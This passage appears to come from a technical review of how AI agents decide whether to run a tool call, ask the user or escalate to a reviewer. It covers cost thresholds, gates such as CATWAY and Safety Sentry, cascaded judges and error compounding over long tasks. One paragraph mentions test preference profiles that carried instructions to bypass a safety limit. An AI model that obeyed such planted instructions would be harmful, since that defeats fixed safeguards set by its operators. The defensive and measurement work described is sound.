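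Human review can break the assumption too, because reviewers mostly see doubtful cases. In *Careful Judge*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) address this for yes/no decisions by weighting past reviews by their relevance to the current case. Their system keeps learning from reviewers and adjusts its threshold after each update. On four datasets covering language, images, driving and robotics, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human reviews than the methods they compared it with. The guarantee holds only if reviewers are correct and new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so it would not cover a sudden change in the tools or the requests.

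## When to ask the user and when to escalate

A system that decides not to run a call immediately can ask the user or escalate to a human reviewer or a stronger model. Asking takes little effort, but it only helps if the user can supply the missing information. Escalating takes more time or money, but it can catch other kinds of error. If the confidence scores are calibrated, the time, effort and money each action takes determine the thresholds for choosing between them.

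### Thresholds for three actions

Suppose a wrong call costs 100, a question costs 2 and an escalation costs 10. A question prevents 70% of errors, and the reviewer makes no mistakes. If p is the probability that the call is right and x = 1 − p is the probability that it is wrong, the expected costs are:

Act = 100x

Ask = 2 + 0.3 × 100x = 2 + 30x

Escalate = 10

Acting has a lower expected loss than asking when 70(1 − p) < 2, where p is the call's confidence score, so p must be above 0.971. Asking has a lower expected loss than escalating when 30(1 − p) < 8, so p must be above 0.733. The system should therefore run calls that score above 0.971, ask the user about those between 0.733 and 0.971, and escalate the rest.

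| Score | Act | Ask | Escalate | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 2.3 | 10 | Act |
| 0.95 | 5 | 3.5 | 10 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 20 | 8 | 10 | Ask |
| 0.60 | 40 | 14 | 10 | Escalate |

In general, let C be the cost of a wrong call, q the cost of a question, e the cost of an escalation and s the share of errors that a question prevents. The thresholds are:

Act above 1 − q / (s × C)

Ask above 1 − (e − q) / ((1 − s) × C)

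Asking is the best action for some scores only if q is less than s × e. With the costs above, a question has to prevent more than 20% of errors. If it prevents only 10%, asking costs 2 + 90x, and at every score either acting or escalating costs less. The system should then act when the score is above 0.9 and escalate when it is below. The cost of a wrong call doesn't appear in q < s × e, so raising that cost doesn't make a question worth asking if it fails this condition.

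We can apply these costs to the 1,000 invented calls from the risk-coverage example. Running all of them would cost 15,400. Running only those with confidence above 0.9 and escalating the rest would cost 5,400, and using all three actions would cost 4,400. The last option means asking users 400 questions, which is only worthwhile if they read them.

### What a question can fix

The share of errors that a question prevents depends on why the call might be wrong.

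The model may be unsure what the user wants. In the Omega Industries request, for example, the user didn't specify whether to buy or sell 150 shares. Only the user knows which they intended, and they can resolve the doubt with one answer.

The uncertainty may instead concern the model's competence. In Eisele's refund example, the user clearly requested 19 cents, but the model entered 1,900 in the call. If asked, the user can only repeat the amount, and a model that confuses cents and euros may make the same mistake again. A reviewer or a stronger model is more likely to correct it.

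Users can request and confirm calls they don't have permission to make. For example, a salesperson might ask for a discount larger than the company lets them grant. The call could score close to 1 because it matches the request exactly, and the salesperson would confirm it if asked, but the decision belongs to a manager.

Suppose two calls both score 0.85, and a question prevents 90% of errors about the user's wish but only 10% of errors of competence.

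| | Share order | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of misreading the user's wish | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Probability of an error of competence | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Cost of acting | 15 | 15 |
| Cost of asking | 5.9 | 13.1 |
| Cost of escalating | 10 | 10 |
| Best action | Ask | Escalate |

A single confidence score, however well calibrated, isn't enough for the system to decide whether to ask the user or escalate. The system also needs an estimate of where the doubt comes from. Ordinary code can check many permissions, such as a discount limit, before the system considers any score.

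### Separate numbers for the request and the action

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, June 2026) tests a prompt that makes an agent report two kinds of doubt separately. At each step, the agent first rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (nothing is left open) through 0.5 (at least one detail is missing) to 1 (critical details are missing). It then chooses an action and states its confidence in that action. If it rates the request 0.5 or higher, it asks the user a question. The method needs no token probabilities or repeated sampling, so it works with closed models.

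The tests used a simulated online shop and household. Matsnev removed details, such as the colour of a product or the place to put a mug, from half of the tasks. If the agent asked about one of these tasks, the simulation revealed the full request. The labels recorded whether a task was missing details, not whether each action was right.

Matsnev used F1 to measure how well agents decided when to ask. F1 combines the share of questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete tasks that the agent asked about. Across five models, the average F1 was 0.46 in the shop and 0.68 in the household. This was about 0.28 higher than for agents that stated a single confidence, and 0.21 higher than for agents that also kept their earlier confidence in memory.

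The best threshold varied between models. In the household, GPT-5.1 asked the user about 48% of the incomplete tasks, and 94% of its questions were warranted. When the threshold was raised to 0.75, it asked about only 4% of the incomplete tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp did best at 0.75, with an F1 of 0.88. In the shop, GPT-5.1 performed poorly even at the standard threshold, asking about only 11% of the incomplete tasks.

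Separating the two numbers did not make the confidence in the action well calibrated. GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every method on every set of tasks, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. The longer prompt may also have distracted the models. Matsnev found agents spending much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete. Average task success was 27.0% with the longer prompt and 28.6% with the simplest one, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

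A model's judgment about when to ask the user also doesn't reliably predict whether it will ask. *DelegationBench* (2026) presents models with 156 scenarios in which an agent proposes an action. Every model tested stopped to ask the user less often when acting than when judging. Software outside the model should therefore enforce the rule for when to ask.

### CATWAY, a gate for robot instructions

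A gate is software that decides what happens to a proposed action. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) derives one from how serious different errors would be. The gate decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and estimates how much doubt there is and where it comes from. None of the results come from tool calls, but the decision is similar.

CATWAY distinguishes four conditions. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible because the robot lacks something it needs, or unsafe. The last group includes instructions from people who have no authority to give them. The loss matrix sets the cost of each action under each condition:

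| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

For each action, the gate multiplies the losses by the probabilities of the conditions and adds them up. It then picks the action with the lowest total. With this matrix, the rule simplifies to:

- Execute if P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe).
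- Refuse if 4 × P(infeasible) + 5 × P(unsafe) > 3.
- Otherwise, ask.

The robot can act differently on two instructions that each have a 0.90 probability of being clear. If the other 0.10 is split into 0.08 for ambiguous and 0.02 for infeasible, the right side of the first rule is 0.44 and the robot executes the instruction. If it is split into 0.08 for unsafe and 0.02 for ambiguous, the right side is 1.54 and the robot asks.

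Derner also proves that asking a question is worthwhile only when the cost of the question plus the expected cost of the decision after the answer is lower than the cost of the best decision without asking. It is therefore never worth asking a question whose answer could not change the decision. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a cost of 2 instead of 1, because a person who insists might persuade the robot to carry it out.

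A language model classifies each instruction ten times into one of the four conditions, then rates its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1 in an eleventh generation. A logistic regression turns the classifications and ratings into a probability for each condition. Derner fitted the regression on 432 labelled household instructions and used it unchanged in all tests. A variant, CATWAY-Lite, needs only two generations because it replaces the ten classifications with one set of probabilities stated by the model.

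The tests used Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without reasoning. They covered new household instructions, two robot domains that Derner wrote for the study (an assembly cell and a delivery robot), and TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home navigation instructions by other researchers. The table gives the mean loss per instruction, averaged over the six model settings.

| Method | Generations | Household | New robot domains | TRUST-NAV |
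|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| CATWAY-Lite | 2 | 0.325 | 0.073 | 0.126 |
| One threshold on the vote | 10 | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| Prompt that states the loss matrix | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Agent without a gate | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Direct prompt to execute, ask or refuse | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

On household instructions, CATWAY's mean loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the two prompts and the agent without a gate. Its loss was significantly lower in all 18 comparisons with them. It was also significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons in the new domains and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV, and never significantly higher.

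These three alternatives had no labelled examples. The rule with one threshold on the vote used the same 432 examples as CATWAY, and the two did not differ significantly outside the household domain. After seeing test results, Derner also defined the 120 candidate gates and the rule for choosing among them, although the choice itself used only the household examples.

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the models, even after a scripted user insisted. The direct prompt executed one unsafe instruction in 852 decisions, so this result doesn't distinguish the two methods. CATWAY had a lower loss but was more cautious, immediately executing 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the direct prompt.

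The loss matrix is separate from the probabilities, so an operator can change the penalties without new labels or refitting. When Derner varied the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction from 5 to 100, the mean loss in the new domains stayed between 0.050 and 0.091. A developer could use the same design for tool calls, with a different matrix for each tool.

Stating the costs in a prompt takes far fewer resources, and for four of the six model settings it did about as well as CATWAY outside the household domain. Three of those four used reasoning. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) reports a similar pattern in tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. Models' own thresholds varied widely, and neither size nor architecture predicted them. Telling models the costs helped mainly those that reason. Developers who rely on a prompt should therefore retest it with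 every new model.

### Why a unanimous vote defeats a gate

Ten votes for "clear" don't prove that an instruction is clear. A gate that uses only the vote therefore adds a small constant, ν, to the count of each condition, which gives:

P(clear) = (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν)

With Derner's loss matrix, the gate executes the instruction only if this probability is above 0.893, which requires ν to be below 0.417. The value of ν fitted on labelled data therefore determines whether the gate executes either all instructions with a unanimous "clear" vote or none of them.

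For Gemma without reasoning, ν was 0.447 and the probability was 0.886. The probability fell just short of the limit, so the gate asked the user about every instruction that got ten votes for "clear". Since 98% of this model's votes on the calibration data were unanimous, the gate never executed a clear instruction in any test. The same happened with Claude Haiku without reasoning.

This caution made sense for household instructions, where 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. In the new domains, all 42 such votes were right and every question was unnecessary. On TRUST-NAV, the vote-only gate had a loss of 0.490 with Gemma, compared with 0.091 for CATWAY. A slightly lower ν would have avoided the failure, so which models failed was partly chance.

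The three ratings solve the problem because they vary even when the vote does not. After a unanimous "clear" vote, CATWAY can execute the instruction if the ratings for ambiguity and risk are low, but it asks a question if they are higher. In the new domains, it executed 89% to 100% of the instructions with unanimous "clear" votes, depending on the model. Systems that sample tool calls are likely to need a similar second signal, since some closed models write the same call almost every time.

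### Gates built for tool calls

Derner compares CATWAY with eleven earlier gates, six of them for robots. Two of the others, Safety Sentry and CASEL, decide what to do with each tool call.

In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to choose between executing a call, asking a person and refusing. The calls came from public benchmarks and from agents working in real software, such as code hosting, ticketing and health records systems. Two language models labelled each call using a list of 14 patterns, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

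The guard refuses a call if "refuse" is its most probable decision. Otherwise it computes

Score = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and runs the call if the score reaches a threshold. The table shows two kinds of error on 1,436 test calls. The over-ask rate is the share of calls labelled "execute" that the guard asked about, and the under-ask rate is the share of calls labelled "ask" that it ran.

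| Guard | Accuracy | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% |

Part of the guard's lead comes from training on the same labelling rules that the test used. On an email service that Chen and colleagues left out of the training data, the guard's accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, and the guard's over-ask rate rose to 16.5%. The labels record whether a call should prompt a question, not whether the call was right, so the guard's score doesn't measure confidence that a call is correct.

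The threshold that minimised the sum of the two error rates was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Chen and colleagues set thresholds by hand and acknowledge that a new setting may take some trial and error. The formulas for three actions could replace this manual step only if the scores were calibrated.

CASEL derives its decisions from costs. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, give the system six options: run the call, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), ask the user, get human approval, or do nothing. An ambiguous request leads directly to a question. For other calls, the system estimates the cost of each option as

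Cost = share of errors left × P(wrong) × harm + cost of computing + cost of human time

Calls with the same probability of error can therefore get different treatment. A harmless lookup runs immediately, a change that the system can undo goes to the sandbox, and an irreversible payment goes to a person for approval. When the researchers removed the sandbox and human approval, leaving only verification, the share of simulated runs with a serious error rose from 7.0% to 15.5%.

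The simulation assumes that 42% of errors remain after verification, 15% after a sandbox trial and 4% after human approval. The results therefore compare ways of allocating checks but don't show how many errors the checks would catch in practice. The main tests also left out questions to the user.

### Escalating to a stronger model

A stronger model is faster than a human reviewer, and a system can reserve it for cases where a cheaper judge has low confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tested this with Jev as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the second. The judges compared pairs of written answers, not tool calls. If Jev gave its preferred answer a probability below 0.9, the pair went to GPT-6 Astra without Jev's verdict.

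| Test pairs | Jev alone | With escalation | GPT-6 alone | Share escalated | Fee compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Two new sets, 570 pairs | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

Escalation can beat using the stronger judge alone because the two judges make partly different mistakes. The savings depend on how often the first judge has high confidence, and they shrank to a quarter on the new sets, where Jev was much weaker.

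The researchers chose a threshold for each new set using 100 labelled pairs. They compared the combined system's accuracy with that of GPT-6 alone at every possible threshold. They picked the lowest threshold at which the loss was probably no more than two points, using the lower end of a 95% confidence bound. On one set, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, but the loss could be as high as 4.3 points under the bound, so they raised the threshold to 0.95. With about 100 labels, using the bound instead of the plain average cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

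Jev did about as well as GPT-6 when it could judge by reading the text alone, for example when checking an answer against supplied evidence. It did worse than GPT-6 on mathematics, code and logic, where a judge has to work out the result. Comparing an order number in a call with the one in the request only requires reading, but checking a computed total is closer to the mathematics tasks.

Escalation fails if the first judge is confidently wrong. Jev's probabilities separated its right and wrong verdicts less well when the worse answer was more elaborately written, with an AUROC of 0.76 instead of 0.84. On general prose without a reference text, its top probability averaged 0.91, but it agreed with only 53.5% of the labels. The AUROC there was 0.50, so no threshold can help choose which verdicts to escalate.

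### Errors that both stages share

A second stage can't correct a mistake that it also makes. On the full JudgeBench set, Jev made 75 errors and GPT-6 repeated 15 of them. GPT-6 also got 9 pairs wrong that Jev had right, so escalating everything would have reduced the number of errors by 51.

The overlap is greatest where the first judge is certain. Across three sets of tasks, Jev gave its verdict a probability of 1 on 2,332 items and was wrong on about 50 by the official labels. The two judges differed on only two of these items. However, many of the shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. On one set, a reviewer examined 26 items that both judges had apparently got wrong, and the evidence contradicted the label on 24.

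*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) describes an assistant that decides whether a company should commit to a sales quote, commit with conditions or hold, and whether a manager should see the quote. The decisions are simulated and are not tool calls. A fast language model decides first. If it is unsure, a slower model reasons about the case, although this second model added almost nothing. If the slower model is also unsure, the decision goes to a salesperson.

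The slower model settled only 1.5% of the decisions about committing, because Liu and Du had set its confidence threshold at 0.997 to keep its error rate at 10% or below. On a subset of 30 simulated negotiations, the assistant made the same decisions as the slower model working alone, with a median time of 2.7 seconds instead of 47. Liu and Du conclude that a deployment could skip the second decision stage. A developer can check in advance whether a second stage is useful by running it on labelled calls that the first stage could not settle and counting the errors it corrects and the errors it adds.

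In this system, ordinary code sends a quote to a manager for approval whenever the discount exceeds the salesperson's limit or the profit margin is too low, regardless of the models' confidence. These rules covered 643 of 1,512 decisions. Another 295 went to the salesperson, and the system settled the remaining 574, including 53 that it sent to the manager. People therefore handled at least 991 decisions, about two thirds of the total.

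### Reviewers who make mistakes

The thresholds for three actions assumed a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer misses a share r of the wrong calls, escalating costs 10 + 100rx instead of 10, and asking becomes the better choice for more calls:

| Wrong calls the reviewer misses | Escalate below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.733 |
| 10% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.20 |
| 30% | Never |

At 30%, the reviewer prevents no more errors than a question does and costs five times as much. The threshold for acting is 0.971 in every row. Escalation is even less attractive if the reviewer also blocks correct calls.

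Reviewers are likely to make more mistakes on escalated calls than on average, because escalated calls are harder. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 was right on 94.4% of the items where Jev's confidence was high, but on only 75.0% of those that a threshold of 0.9 would escalate. Jev was right on 67.7% of the items that would be escalated, so escalating them would have removed less than a quarter of the errors. A developer should therefore measure a reviewer's accuracy on escalated calls, not on a random sample.

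A system that learns from its reviewers, like the one Zhang and colleagues describe in *Careful Judge*, can also learn their mistakes. If a reviewer repeatedly approved refunds in the wrong currency, the system would learn to approve them itself.

A developer can estimate how often reviewers make mistakes by adding calls with known labels to the queue and preventing those calls from running. If reviewers miss more of the incorrect calls late in a shift or on busy days, they are probably tired or overloaded. Sending the most harmful calls to two reviewers helps only if the second doesn't see the first reviewer's answer.

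### Limited reviewer time

With the original costs, the system would escalate 200 of the 1,000 invented calls, half scoring 0.60 and half scoring 0.30. Suppose reviewers have time for only 100. Escalating a call costs 10. Asking the user costs 14 for a call at 0.60 and 23 for a call at 0.30, so review saves 4 on the first and 13 on the second. The reviewers should take the calls at 0.30, and the system should ask the user about those at 0.60.

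Raising the assumed cost of an escalation until the queue fits the available time has the same effect. At a cost of 15 instead of 10, the system escalates only calls with confidence below 0.567. The higher cost is reasonable because each review now takes time away from another call.

When calls differ in how much harm they could do, their priority for review should depend on potential harm as well as confidence. In the CASEL simulation, ranking calls by the probability of error alone left 14.8% of runs with a serious error. Ranking them by probability times harm lowered this to 5.8% with the same amount of computation, but sent 12.6% of actions to people. CASEL's own rule sent 8.7% of actions to people and left 7.0% of runs with a serious error.

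Needless escalations use up the same time. Liu and Du counted 90 of them among the 869 decisions the fixed rules didn't cover. Of the 53 cases the system sent to the manager on its own, only 11 deserved attention. A manager who finds nothing wrong in four out of five cases may start checking them less carefully.

### Users who approve without reading

Asking too often can make the questions useless. Chen and colleagues cite long-standing research on alarm fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them. They warn that routine interruptions train users to approve even the most serious alerts, but did not measure this.

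In the three-action example, a question prevents 70% of errors if users read it. If they read only one question in four and approve the rest, it prevents 17.5%, which is below the 20% needed for asking to be worthwhile at all. The burden of 400 questions per 1,000 calls would then outweigh the benefit of the errors they prevent. A system can avoid some of these questions by raising the penalty it assigns to each one as the user receives more.

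A specific question should catch more errors than a generic one, provided that the system can identify which detail is in doubt. A user can click "Continue?" without reading it, but has to notice the choice to answer "Do you want to buy or sell these 150 shares?"

Recorded preferences can reduce the number of questions an agent asks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, some users had approved certain routine work in advance, while others wanted to confirm anything irreversible. On calls where such a preference changed the right decision, Safety Sentry was 87.0% accurate, compared with 56.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. But a stored preference can also be an attack, and some test profiles included instructions to bypass a safety limit, so the software should not let a preference override a fixed rule.

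Derner suggests monitoring how often users confirm an instruction unchanged after a question. A rising share can mean that the system asks too often. For tool calls, it can also mean that users have stopped reading the questions. The share alone doesn't show which is happening, but reviewers can find out by labeling a sample of confirmed calls as right or wrong without seeing the user's answers. If nearly all the calls are right, the system should ask less often. If many are wrong, the questions aren't catching errors, and the system should reword them or escalate those calls instead.

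## Tasks made of many calls

A single request can take dozens of tool calls. To rebook a trip, an assistant may look up the old booking, search for flights, compare prices, pay and email the new itinerary. The user needs the whole task to succeed, and a calibrated score for each call doesn't give the probability of that.

### How small errors add up

If twenty calls are independent and each is right with probability 0.98, the probability that all of them are right is

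0.98²⁰ = 0.67

For a 95% chance that all twenty calls are correct, each call needs a 0.95^(1/20) = 0.9974 probability of being correct. That is one error in about 390 calls instead of one in 50. Jev's steps of 0.01 are too coarse to express a score of 0.9974.

The same formula gives the number of calls at which the chance of an error-free run drops to one half. That number is about 34 at an accuracy of 0.98 per call, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

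Calibration errors grow in the same way. If calls that score 0.98 are right only 97% of the time, multiplying the scores for twenty calls gives 67%, but the true chance that all twenty are right is 54%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured this effect on chains of four questions, without tool calls. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.20 on single answers. Multiplying the four values gave an ECE of 0.36 to 0.53 for the chain.

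### Linked errors

Multiplying the calls' scores assumes that the calls succeed or fail independently. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show how wrong the product can be when they don't. Suppose two calls both succeed if the coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each call, and the product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second call needs tails instead, the scores are still calibrated, but the task never succeeds.

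For two calls with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two calls each have a 0.9 probability of success, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 if they are independent, 0.855 if the correlation ρ between their outcomes is 0.5, and 0.90 if they always succeed or fail together.

The difference is larger over twenty calls. Suppose a model makes no errors on 90% of tasks but misunderstands the other 10%, where only 80% of its calls are right. Its overall accuracy per call is 98%, so if errors were independent, about 67% of tasks would be free of errors. Because the errors are concentrated in a few tasks, the actual share is about 90%.

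The probability that every call in a task is right equals the product of each call's probability of being right given that all earlier calls were right. A score for call 12 should therefore use what happened in calls 1 to 11, and checking its calibration requires runs with no errors in those calls. Such runs become rare in long tasks.

The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that real agents can do better or worse than simple compounding predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but 22.2% of tasks four times as long, below the 33% that compounding predicts. Averaged over ten models, success fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is above the 34% predicted by compounding from that average.

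One reason for a faster fall is that accuracy can drop during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a mean per-step accuracy of 0.58 in the first third of long runs and 0.44 in the last third. Earlier mistakes may cause later ones, but the last steps of a task may also be harder.

### Repairing an earlier call

A wrong call doesn't always ruin the task. An agent that opens the wrong file can open another one, and many correct BFCL turns contained a failed call that the model then repaired. If an agent repairs half of its errors, the success rate in the twenty-call example rises from 67% to 82% (0.99²⁰).

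Repairs use up time and calls, though. Lin and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent gives text commands and has at most 50 steps. A planning program computed how many steps remained to the goal, so the researchers could see when an action made things worse. After a first error, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B got back to their earlier distance from the goal in about 60% of runs. But only 10% and 8% of all runs with an error succeeded, respectively, because recovering had used too many of the 50 steps.

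An agent also has to notice the error before it can repair it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own mistakes. In the ALFWorld tests, the models' average confidence in their first wrong action was about 0.85.

### Right calls, wrong plan

A task can fail even when every call is correct for its step. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest way to reach Lisbon by noon on Tuesday. The assistant searches flights from one airport and books the cheapest. Each call has the right function and arguments for its step and might deserve a score of 0.999, but the plan left out a second nearby airport that had a cheaper flight.

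The probability of success therefore has two parts:

P(task succeeds) = P(plan is right) × P(all calls are right, given a right plan)

If the plan has a 0.85 probability of being right and the calls together have a 0.95 probability of being right, the whole task has a probability of about 0.81. Better scores for single calls cannot reveal the 0.15 probability that the plan is wrong. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, finds that agents often fail a whole task after making most of the individual calls correctly.

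A developer could instead label a call correct only if the task can still succeed after it. Booking the expensive flight would then be labeled an error. But nobody can observe this label while the agent is working, because it depends on everything that could still happen.

### Predicting success before the first call

Estimating the chance that a whole task will succeed could help a system decide whether to start the task or give it to a stronger model. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested such estimates on tasks that agents carry out by running commands in a terminal, such as configuring a server. Each model read only the task description and stated its probability of success. The researchers averaged five estimates per task and compared the average with the results of up to 32 attempts.

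| Model | Overestimate on TBLite, 100 tasks | Overestimate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

The two 9-billion-parameter models were more overconfident than GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A system that escalated tasks only when the predicted chance of success was low would have left this one with Qwen3.5-9B.

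The smaller models were also worse at judging finished work. From 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task, GLM-5.2 picked a successful one 64.6% of the time, compared with 54.2% for Qwen3.5-9B itself. Random selection would have succeeded 42.0% of the time and perfect selection 85.0%.

### Confidence during a task

Lin and colleagues also follow confidence as a task proceeds. Their taxonomy sorts 120 papers by the source of uncertainty, the method of estimating it and the stage of the agent's work. The five sources are ambiguous requests, missing knowledge, unreliable tools, errors carried over from earlier steps and misleading messages from other agents. An error from an earlier step may require a new plan rather than a question to the user.

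In the experiments, an agent stated at every step its confidence in the current action and its estimate of the probability that the whole task would succeed. The researchers compared the task-success estimates with the final outcome, using a version of ECE that pools the estimates from all steps. They call this metric trajectory-checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE). As a baseline, they predicted success from only the number of steps taken so far.

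One set of tasks was 300 HotpotQA questions, which an agent answered by searching supplied passages in at most six steps. The other was ALFWorld. The agents chose actions and read the results, but they wrote the actions as plain text commands instead of structured function calls.

| Task, model and score | TC-ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B** | | | |
| Stated probability of success | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.59 |
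| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.63 |
| Number of steps only | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.56 |
| **ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B** | | | |
| Stated probability of success | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.53 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.73 |
| Number of steps only | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.76 |
| **ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| Stated probability of success | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.29 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.66 |
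| Number of steps only | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.77 |

On ALFWorld, the step count predicted whether a run would succeed better than the model's stated probability did. Successful runs tend to finish early, so a run that is still going at step 40 will probably fail. Llama's stated probability ranked runs worse than chance. On HotpotQA, the stated probability ranked runs slightly better than the step count did, but the difference could be due to chance.

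The models didn't lower their estimates enough as runs got longer. The next table shows the stated probability minus the actual success rate near the start of a run and near the step limit. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Task and model | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −0.12 | +0.42 |
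| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.30 | +0.83 |

The late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 estimates, but all four settings show the same trend. Pooling the steps can hide this trend, because early underconfidence offsets late overconfidence. A single recalibration map lowered the pooled error for Qwen2.5-32B from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late errors almost unchanged. A developer should therefore include the number of steps taken as an input to the map, and check calibration separately for early and late steps.

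On ALFWorld, confidence in single actions was 0.11 to 0.31 too low, while late estimates for the whole task were far too high. Checking the calibration of one is therefore little help in judging the other.

Errors were also linked in ALFWorld. Multiplying Qwen3.5-9B's measured accuracy at each of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of completing them all without an error, but the model actually did so 62% of the time. Over 50 steps, the calculated chance was 14% and the actual rate was 27%.

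### Scoring a finished run

A judge can read all of a run once it is over. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) split the claim that an agent succeeded into smaller claims. For a software repair, these might be that the bug is gone and that the change caused no new one. A language model finds evidence for and against each claim in the record of the run, then estimates the probability of each claim in a separate request. Multiplying these probabilities gives the score for the task.

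EnterpriseOps-Gym, one of the three benchmarks, consists of business workflows with many tool calls, and the agents completed 39% of its tasks. Asking Qwen-3.8 27B directly whether a run had succeeded gave an ECE of 0.49 and an AUROC of 0.60. With separate claims, ECE fell to 0.13, but AUROC rose only to 0.62. On software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.09, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.57. The method mainly corrects overconfidence and does not reliably improve detection of failed runs.

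Each estimate cost 4 to 7 cents and needed no labelled runs or access to token probabilities. The estimates could help decide which finished tasks a person should review.

### Separate scores for parts of a step

A single number per step doesn't show whether the model doubts its choice of tool, the arguments or the meaning of an earlier result. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plans to separate them. The method would divide the model's reasoning before a call into planning, tool selection and argument construction, and compute a confidence for each from the token probabilities. It would combine these into a raw score and carry confidence forward from the previous step:

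Confidence = δ × raw score + (1 − δ) × previous confidence × γ

The weight δ sets how much the current step counts. The discount γ depends on the last tool result, which the method sorts into types such as success, error or empty. In effect, γ is the probability the model had given to the type that occurred. Suppose δ is 0.4, the raw score is 0.90 and the previous confidence was 0.95. If the model had given success a probability of 1 and the call succeeded, the new confidence is 0.93. If the call returned an error and the model had given that a probability of 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.42.

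One weakness of this design is that it applies almost no discount when a model correctly predicts an error. The categories are also too coarse to catch a successful lookup of the wrong company. The proposal has no calibration results for tool calls yet. An earlier version without tools had an ECE of 0.036 on mathematics questions and 0.051 on questions about cause and effect.

*Agent Seer* (2026) uses a language model to grade tool calls on whether a tool was needed, which tools the agent chose, their order and their arguments. The grades measure quality and are not probabilities. The system averages them, which can hide a single wrong amount in the arguments.

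### Calling, asking, refusing or confirming

In a long conversation, the right next step may not be a tool call. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies each response as calling a tool, asking the user, refusing or confirming. In the title, "calibration" means choosing the right kind of action in context, rather than agreement between scores and accuracy. The study does not measure probabilities.

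The researchers used 800 multi-turn BFCL conversations. In 200 of them, the user leaves out a required detail, so the model should ask for it. In another 200, a function the task needs is missing at first, so the model should say it can't do the task. The table compares how often models took the right kind of action at any point with how often they passed the benchmark.

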